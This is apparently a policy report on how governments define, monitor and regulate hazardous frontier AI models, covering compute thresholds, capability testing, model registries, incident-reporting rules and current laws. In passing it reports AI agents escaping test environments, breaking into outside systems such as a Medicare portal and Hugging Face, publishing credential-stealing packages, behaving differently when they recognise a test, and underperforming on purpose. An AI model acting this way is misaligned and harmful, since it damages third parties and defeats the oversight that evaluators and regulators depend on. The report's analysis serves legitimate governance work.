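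Proxies for new technology tend to fail quickly. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home copying of digital music, expecting that people would use digital tape recorders. Its definition excluded recordings on computer hard drives, so the law did not cover an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer, and it was obsolete within six years. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the country, had too broad a definition. It covered ordinary new cars that could brake automatically to avoid a collision, and the legislature had to replace it.

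The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the control of supercomputer exports. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of any computer that could do more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials raised the limit six times, reaching 85 billion in 2000. By then, buyers could link many cheap unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. The government nevertheless kept this measure until 2006.

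Companies also design products to avoid rules based on proxies. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops target those made by splicing genes. Wang and colleagues describe how seed producers instead turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. An AI developer could likewise stop training just below a threshold, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. To prevent evasion through distillation, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

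Wang and colleagues would use technical proxies only when three conditions hold. Rules about uses and consequences must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the proxy-based rule must do more good than harm. Biased hiring fails the first condition because employment law already covers it. Agents that escape during tests meet the first condition because no user is at fault, but whether they meet the second depends on how severe a break-in they could cause.

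The Institute for Law & AI recommends that lawmakers state the purpose of a rule in its text, review it often and let an agency update it quickly. Quick updates are possible. When Nvidia redesigned its chips in 2023 to fall just outside American export controls, the Commerce Department changed the rule and put the change into force in less than a week. But a company planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply, and judges may object to officials who can redefine a licence requirement whenever they like. A sensible compromise would let an agency change the threshold on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, and require it to explain each change. SB 53 does only part of this, because a state department reviews the definitions every year but only the legislature can change them.

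### How big the developer is

California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's 2025 version instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but the amended law uses California's revenue test.

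Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to the tax authorities, and a revenue test spares small firms paperwork they can't afford. But revenue has little to do with danger. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, the 66-day training run above would cost about $160 million. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could pay for that, and its model would be just as hazardous as the same model from Google.

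The revenue test also conflicts with the best argument for regulating before harm occurs, which is that lawsuits do little to deter a company too poor to pay for the damage. Small developers of dangerous models therefore most need advance rules. California puts some lighter duties on them, and there may be few such developers today, but a licensing scheme should not exempt developers for being small. It would be better to reduce their compliance costs, for example by having a government body test their models for free.

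The EU looks at a model's reach as well as its developer. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it can consider how many people and businesses use it, and the Act presumes a high impact if there are at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach measures risk more than hazard. A faulty model can do more damage with a million users than with ten, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory could be hazardous even if it has no users.

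### Measuring what a model can do

If lawmakers care about dangerous abilities, the obvious approach is to test for them. The companies' own danger levels and the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities both work this way. But it is hard to turn such a definition into a measurement that both a company and a regulator will accept.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose giving a model a set of established tests in science, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so a statistical technique can combine the scores into a single measure of general ability. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its score reached that of a reference model, such as GPT-4o. Evaluators could save effort by stopping early if a model did badly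 on individual tests. The paper recommends updating the tests and the reference model every six months.

The frequent updates are necessary. One of the suggested tests, a set of programming problems called SWE-bench Verified, was found to be flawed about a year after the proposal. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found in February 2026 that more than half had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now rates the whole test as flawed.

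A more serious limitation is that the combined score measures general ability, not danger. A model that excels at mathematics may know little about pathogens, while one trained for hacking might have a modest overall score. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that programming tests would not help judge biological abilities. The method suits the EU's definition, which concerns the most advanced models. A law on hazardous models would need separate tests for each danger, such as AISI's simulated networks.

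Test scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. The weights were the same both times. If a law set the threshold at 80%, the tester's choice of software would decide whether the law covered the model.

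When a model's score depends on the software used with it, the higher score is usually the relevant one for a safety test, because criminals will also look for the software that gets the most out of the model. But testers cannot be sure they have found the best set-up, so a model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success. A company that wants to avoid regulation can take advantage of this by not trying very hard to find a good set-up, and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against deliberate underperformance.

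A model can also make test results a less reliable guide to its real-world behaviour by recognising that it is being tested. In one OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked outside projects in AISI's simulations partly because it thought it was in a simulation.

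A model that recognises a test can distort some measurements more than others. A model that takes over a simulated network has the necessary skill, even if it knew the network was simulated. A test of whether a model would attack without permission is much easier to distort, because it measures what the model chooses to do. A law should therefore rely more on tests of ability than on tests of good behaviour. This approach would also fit a definition based on hazard.

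### A good test can still flag mostly harmless models

Suppose a regulator tests 500 models, of which 5 are hazardous. The test catches 90% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will flag 4 or 5 of the hazardous models, plus about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the about 29 flagged models are hazardous, even though the test classifies about 95% of all models correctly.

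Harmless models outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The regulator can reduce false alarms by first using a compute threshold to narrow the pool. If the threshold leaves 50 models, including all 5 hazardous ones, the ratio falls to 9 to 1.

| | All 500 models | The 50 above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models | 5 | 5 |
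| Hazardous models flagged (90%) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless models flagged (5%) | 24.75 | 2.25 |
| Total flagged | about 29 | about 7 |
| Share of flagged models that are hazardous | 15% | 67% |

This is the best use for compute thresholds, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats them as a filter that triggers closer examination. The filter would miss a hazardous model that took little compute to train, so the regulator would never test it. As training becomes more efficient, more of the five would fall below the threshold.

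A flagged model should be tested further, not banned. A false alarm might delay a developer by a few weeks, while a missed model could contribute to a disaster, so a more sensitive test may be worth using. A test that caught 99% of hazardous models but wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones would flag about 104 of the 500. That is a lot of work for a small agency, but much less for one that had already narrowed the list to 50.

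The figures of 90% and 5% are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Doctors can find out how accurate a cancer test is by checking its results against biopsies, but AI testers have no set of models known to be hazardous or harmless to check their tests against. They could make one by training some models to have a dangerous ability and hide it, but a model that became dangerous by accident might be harder to detect.

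### Why no test can be perfect

Testing has some mathematical limits. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.

The proof builds on a 1930s result by the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that no program can always predict whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

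Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect predictor of stopping:

1. Suppose a checker can examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program that is harmless by itself. Write a new program that first runs the harmless one and then, once it has stopped, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if the original program stops.
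4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether the original one stops. Turing proved that no procedure can always determine this, so the checker can't exist.

For example, a program could check the even numbers one by one and delete a hospital's records if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove it for almost three centuries. A regulator would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program is dangerous.

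Rice's theorem, a more general result, extends the limit to every property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

The proof shows that no single procedure can judge every possible program correctly, but people can still judge some programs individually. For example, anyone can see that a program that only adds two numbers is harmless. Detecting every computer virus is impossible for similar reasons, but antivirus software still stops most of them. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can work in practice, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero.

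A regulator can also choose which errors to make. The theorem rules out a checker that always reaches a decision and is never wrong in either direction, but it allows one that approves only what it can show to be safe and rejects everything else. Such a checker would reject the Goldbach program without settling the conjecture, along with many harmless programs too complicated to analyse. Reactor licensing is similar, since an operator that can't show its plant is safe does not get a licence.

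Engineers can already prove that some critical software, such as train-scheduling programs, behaves correctly by restricting what the programs can do. Alfonseca and colleagues think this won't work for a superintelligent machine, which would need broad abilities and information about the whole world to be useful. They are probably right about proofs for such a machine, but a developer can still restrict the system around it, for example by disconnecting it from the network. Cutting the machine off completely would be secure but would give up most of its benefits. It also wouldn't meet their definition of containment, which requires a control strategy that blocks harmful actions and allows all others.

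The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who promises certainty, but it is not a good argument against testing. Practical problems, such as poor test set-ups and models that recognise when they are being tested, will cause many more errors than the mathematical limit.

### How much harm it could do

Compute, capability and developer size are all proxies for possible harm, but a law can also refer to harm directly. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an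 act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

New York's 2025 version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, before the amendments largely adopted California's wording. The EU's definition of systemic risk refers only to a significant impact on the EU market and gives no figures, according to the Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025).

A harm test describes the public's worries better than a FLOP count does, and it does not become outdated, because a billion dollars of damage is equally bad whether the model was trained with 10^26 operations or a tenth as many. The harm thresholds also make it clear that the law is not about rude chatbots or wrong answers to homework questions.

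The drawback of a harm test is that somebody has to predict the harm. California uses the test mainly to say what developers must look out for, and relies on compute to decide which models the law covers. This is sensible because a company can't easily dispute the number of operations used to train a model, but could argue for years about whether a disaster was foreseeable. But a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside the law even if everybody agrees that it could kill hundreds of people.

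Requiring a single incident leaves out harms that add up across many small ones. If criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. Ordinary criminal and consumer law might deal with these thefts better than a law on catastrophes. A rule for hazardous systems does not have to cover every harm, but this one leaves out the kind of damage that AI is most likely to do in the near future.

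The break-ins of July 2026 did far less than $1 billion of damage, but they could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers harm that might happen. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a much worse break-in is "foreseeable and material".

A definition also needs to specify when a system starts to count as hazardous. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts argues that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release, so it may not cover an accident in a developer's own test environment. SB 53 applies earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its use. For agents that escape during tests, this difference in timing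 could matter more than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

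## Monitoring development, copying and use

Once a law has defined hazardous models, an authority has to find them. This is easiest before training starts, because training a frontier model requires chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. It gets harder at each later stage, and once an unknown party has a copy of the weights, the authority may have nothing to observe.

### Chips, electricity and cloud customers

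The earliest sign of a large training run is the purchase of chips. The United States requires a licence to sell many advanced AI chips to China, so officials already have some records of who wants to buy them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then.

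A sales licence records where the buyer says the chips will go, which may not be where they end up. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its list of restricted organisations until 23 November 2026.

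Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. One way is to send the chip a coded message that only it can answer and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. The test would expose a chip that had moved from Singapore to Beijing, but it does not show what the chip is computing.

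Electricity use is harder to disguise. The training run in the earlier example used 50,000 chips for 66 days to reach 10^26 operations. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs 75 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 60,000 American homes. Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, enough for twelve such runs at once. Such a site needs a power contract and building permits, and its cooling equipment is visible from the air. But a data centre that runs an existing model for customers all day uses electricity in much the same way as one that trains a new model.

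Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. A government could require these companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. But a customer could still split a training run between five cloud companies, each of which would see only a fifth of it. The companies would therefore have to report to a single office that could add up the usage. Their reports would also have to cover foreign data centres. Until the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026, Chinese developers could get around the export controls by renting restricted chips in other countries.

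### What goes into a model registry

Chip and power records can reveal a large training run but not the model it produces. A model registry, a government database of frontier models and their developers, would fill part of this gap. The most detailed proposal is *AI Model Registries* by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), who point out that governments already keep registers of medicines and medical devices, and that the EU registers chemicals that companies make or import there in quantities above one tonne a year.

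Under the proposal, a developer would register a model before releasing it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The developer could group related models into a family and keep full details only for the most capable. The table lists some of the information that McKernon and colleagues want in each entry, and how an official might check it.

| Information in the registry | How an official could check it |
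|---|---|
| Training compute, including later training | Compare it with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use |
| Number of parameters | Compare it with the size of the weights file |
| Amount, type and source of training data | Examine samples and purchase records |
| Results of the developer's own tests | Repeat some of them |
| Security protecting the model | Inspect it and stage a mock theft |
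| Monitoring after release | Review recent alarms and how staff responded |

A registry could also hold a fingerprint of each weights file, a short code calculated from the whole file. An official could then confirm that the model on sale is the one that outside testers examined. The fingerprint would not help officials recognise a stolen copy, because changing a single number in the file changes the code.

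The registry would not be a licensing system. McKernon and colleagues left out mandatory safety standards because they thought AI testing in 2024 was too immature for governments to enforce any. Developers would submit the results of any tests they had run, and those that had run none could leave that part blank. This was a reasonable start, but AISI's simulated networks now give a usable measure of hacking ability, so a registry set up today could require a score on them.

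For enforcement, McKernon and colleagues suggest fines proportional to a developer's turnover. They would also require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is in the registry, much as American pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Developers who failed to register would then lose customers. This is a clever incentive for a company that sells access to its models, but it has no effect on one that keeps a model for itself.

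Existing registers contain much less information. The European Commission says developers in the EU notify its AI regulator, the AI Office, of models with systemic risk through a secure platform. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what they must file, mainly their names, offices, principal owners and three contacts. They must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the details change.

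New York's register therefore lists companies, not models. After an incident, an official would know whom to call at OpenAI but could not look up how many models the company has or what they can do. The law lets the state ask for more information, so the register may grow. The law also forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing. Unlike licensing, filing does not require the company to pass a safety test. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the rule covers.

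### Inspectors inside the company

Registering a training run at the start can't show what the model will learn to do during it. Someone has to test the model during training or monitor the work on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and reassigns them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the staff. In September 2026, Amodei proposed something similar for AI in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

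An embedded evaluator could learn things that a written report might omit, such as whether a test machine has an internet connection or whether managers overruled the safety team. Knowing these things could have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins. But an AI company that volunteers to host evaluators can ask them to leave, whereas an NRC inspector has a legal right to enter a nuclear plant. Embedding evaluators would be far more useful if a law guaranteed their access and let them report directly to a regulator.

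Written reports during development are a weaker substitute. From January 2027, large developers must send New York a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California has a similar duty. LawAI's recommendations for California, on the same page as its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, point out that the state receives only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what it reveals by investigating less.

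### Who pays the evaluator?

Before release, outsiders can evaluate the model or audit the company to see whether it did what it promised. AISI evaluates many frontier models before release, but The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* notes that it gets access through voluntary agreements.

New York requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company could meet the second requirement by stating truthfully that none did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows developers to black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

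An outside evaluator is of little use if the company can replace it with a more agreeable one. Financial auditors have had this problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, roughly half of it for consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for complying with the AI Act, defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The definition is good but hard to meet in a tiny industry. An evaluator that gets a fifth of its income from each of five clients would be hurt financially by losing any of them.

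A better arrangement is for developers to pay a levy and for the state to choose the evaluator. From January 2027, New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its AI office, and it could fund evaluations in the same way. The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help it review companies' safety policies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre should not need fees from the companies it evaluates, then, but a donor with large AI investments could create the same conflict of interest.

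### Watching how people use a model

After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can see every request. McKernon and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic use automated filters and look for patterns of abuse. They proposed that developers tell the registry what they monitor, what level of trouble triggers a response and when they would alert the authorities. They did not want governments to watch the traffic directly, at least at first. This monitoring catches careless criminals but works less well against someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from different accounts.

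Employees can report things that instruments don't record, such as a manager's decision to skip a test. California requires AI companies to have whistleblower protections. The EU's Code encourages companies to remind staff of their whistleblowing policy every year and not to retaliate against anyone who has reasonable grounds for reporting a systemic risk to the authorities. New York will accept reports from any member of the public, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These channels are cheap to run and worth having, but a regulator can't rely on them, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career.

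### Incident reports and the Medicare break-in

Companies must also report some accidents themselves. The deadlines vary a great deal.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
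| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |

New York also requires companies to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's Code, a company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

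The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a good test of these rules. The OpenAI agent got in during June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, so OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the victim.

California's law was in force at the time, but it probably did not require a report. A "critical safety incident" there generally means that someone has been hurt, or that a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's definition has begun. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing made public about the Medicare case clearly fits this definition. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline probably would not have applied either.

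The EU's rule is broader only if read generously. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines as the harms in the table other than cybersecurity breaches. LawAI explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so copying files would not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives companies five days to report them. If the guidelines' reading is right and the Act covers the model, OpenAI's report was due by 5 September at the latest. But neither document is binding, and the report would have gone to Brussels, not to the Australian government. OpenAI has not said whether it sent one.

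OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' login details.

LawAI wants California to require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls, a model carries out a cyberattack on its own, or someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no harm follows. This is a clear improvement, because a company can much more easily establish that a break-in happened than judge whether catastrophe has become more likely. The Medicare break-in would have qualified. LawAI also recommends reports of near misses and a state power to compel records and question witnesses, since California currently requires reports to include little more than the date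 and a short description.

Two weaknesses would remain. Every deadline starts when the company finds out about the incident, so a shorter one would not have helped between June and August. LawAI therefore proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The rules also don't require the company to tell the victim. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the law to require this, and in the Medicare case it would have been the most useful rule.

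Companies may still interpret the rules narrowly if they expect to be punished for reporting. In aviation, people who report their own mistakes are protected from some penalties, and LawAI suggests similar protection for AI companies. This protection should not cover a company that delays a report or hides what it knew.

### Training in small pieces

A developer that wanted to hide could divide the 50,000 chips between 25 sites, each with 2,000 chips drawing about 3 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. But chips working on one model constantly exchange results, and long-distance connections are much slower than the cables inside a building. Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then averaging the copies. This wastes some computation, but a secretive developer might accept that. It would still have to buy or rent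 50,000 chips, so sales records are better evidence than electricity use.

Extra training of an existing model is far harder to detect. New York, like California, counts a developer's own later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but this does little about outsiders who adapt an open-weight model. Further training in the MIT influenza experiment cost about $200. At $2 an hour per chip, that pays for 8 chips for about half a day, which provides roughly a millionth of the computation in California's threshold. Electricity meters and cloud reports could not distinguish this from ordinary work.

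### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act's duties generally apply to models that a company has put on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. According to LawAI, the incident probably fell under the Act because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. OpenAI could then hardly omit the internal model from its report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything.

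McKernon and colleagues' registry has the same gap, because developers would have to register a model only before releasing it publicly. Registration at the start of training would close it. New York comes closer by requiring developers to file before they develop a frontier model, but its incident rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model was that large. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

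### A terabyte in two hours

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief who got into a company's network could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, a speed many homes now have.

Someone can steal an AI model by copying it, which leaves the original in place. Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but an inspector who counted a company's copies of a model after such a theft would find none missing. The company's count also changes constantly as it starts and stops copies to meet demand.

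The company can instead monitor outgoing data. A service that sends a billion text answers a day, at about 5 kilobytes each, sends 5 terabytes. A thief who copied 1 terabyte of weights in one night would add a fifth to that day's traffic, which the company should notice. Copying 10 gigabytes a day would take 100 days but add only 0.2% to daily traffic, making the theft harder to detect.

For an unreleased model with few users, the company can limit the connection's speed. At 1 megabit per second, the same terabyte takes about 93 days to copy, but staff can still read the model's text answers comfortably. This is a cheap and effective precaution against theft over the network. It does not stop an insider with physical access to the machines, because a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

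California and New York require a company to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then, the copy could be anywhere. The EU's five-day reporting deadline applies whether or not anyone has been hurt, and it also covers a model that copies itself out of secure storage. An early report can't recover the weights, but it gives the authorities time to warn likely targets and the makers of vulnerable software.

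### Open weights

Anyone can copy an open-weight model without stealing it. The authorities can observe its release and perhaps how often people download it, but not what it does on private computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones, a shorter gap than most of AISI's estimates for hacking.

The delay makes monitoring closed models more useful. If AISI finds that a closed model can take over a well-defended network, defenders can expect a free model with similar skill within months and start repairing the weaknesses the closed model exploited. A software company can fix a known flaw in four months, but that is too little time for every hospital to install the repair, and far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine.

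### What monitoring costs

Registries hold information that rivals would pay for, such as a model's design and the sources of its training data. McKernon and colleagues add that some of it could be dangerous because it might help a careless developer build a powerful model. A database describing every company's security would also be an obvious target for spies. McKernon and colleagues recommend collecting only the information the registry needs. The most sensitive details could stay at the company, where inspectors could read them.

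Secrecy also has drawbacks. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and the public will get only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2028. LawAI notes that California officials have no authority to share a report with other developers that may have the same weakness. Confidential warnings between companies would have few drawbacks, and they might help a great deal when several laboratories are making similar mistakes.

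Usage monitoring intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. They tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that stores these conversations to look for attackers creates a record that hackers or the police may want. Deleting conversations that raise no alarm would limit the damage. Strict monitoring will also push some users towards open-weight models, and criminals have the strongest reason to switch.

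Chip monitoring need not be intrusive if it covers only very large users. Reaching a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, would take 5,000 chips 66 days and cost about $16 million. Few film studios, weather services or drug companies rent that much for a single job. Detecting someone who removes a model's safeguards for $200 would require records on everyone who rents eight chips for an afternoon, including students. That would be surveillance of computing in general, and it would still miss people who own their chips.

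The burden on small developers is light so far. New York exempts academic research at its universities and requires registration only from companies with revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists only two main duties for smaller frontier developers, a basic report when they release a model and incident reports. A company that can spend $160 million on a training run can afford to file these reports. The burden would grow if lawmakers lowered the threshold as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in three years for about $6 million, which many start-ups and universities could afford.

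## Laws in force and bills proposed by December 2026

No government seems to require a licence to train a frontier model. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly make developers publish safety plans and report accidents. Stronger measures, from compulsory audits to prison sentences for building a superintelligence, exist largely as bills in the US Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

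### Voluntary commitments

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments from AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and leaves room for later regulation. Companies that ignore it face no penalty. But the signatories have accepted outside audits in principle, which will make it harder for them to tell Congress that audits are unworkable.

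Britain also depends on voluntary agreements, which give AISI access to models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has told Reuters that the government would consider regulating advanced models if these agreements proved insufficient, according to The Straits Times. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, but the agreement places no duties on developers in either country.

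### Duties to disclose and reduce risk

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

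New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It also requires registration and incident reports within 72 hours, neither of which California requires. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. Companies must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

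A $1 million state penalty would do little to deter a company from skipping a safety measure that costs $1 billion a year. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion $1.5 billion, but even that would outweigh the cost of the measure only if the company expected more than a two-in-three chance of paying it. The state laws therefore work mainly through publicity. They give journalists, investors and rival politicians a written promise to hold the company to, which is useful only if somebody notices when the company breaks it.

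The state laws may not last. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order in favour of a single national policy that would displace them. Orzechowski and colleagues note that the order does not by itself override any state law. Congress could override them, and several of the federal bills would do so if passed.

### Audits

Illinois has gone a step beyond California and New York. Its frontier-safety law, SB 315, requires audits from 2028.

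The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's duties grow with the developer's size.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
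|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
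| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time |

Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, about a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents than in California, because the bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face breach fell outside that definition.

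An ordinary auditor would check only whether the company follows its own framework. The verifier would have the harder job of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model would pass. It would fail under a fixed limit on risk, like the one Wasil and colleagues propose. The benefits test is fairer to useful products, but it lets a developer justify almost any danger by forecasting large enough benefits, and nobody can measure the benefits or the risks well.

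The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

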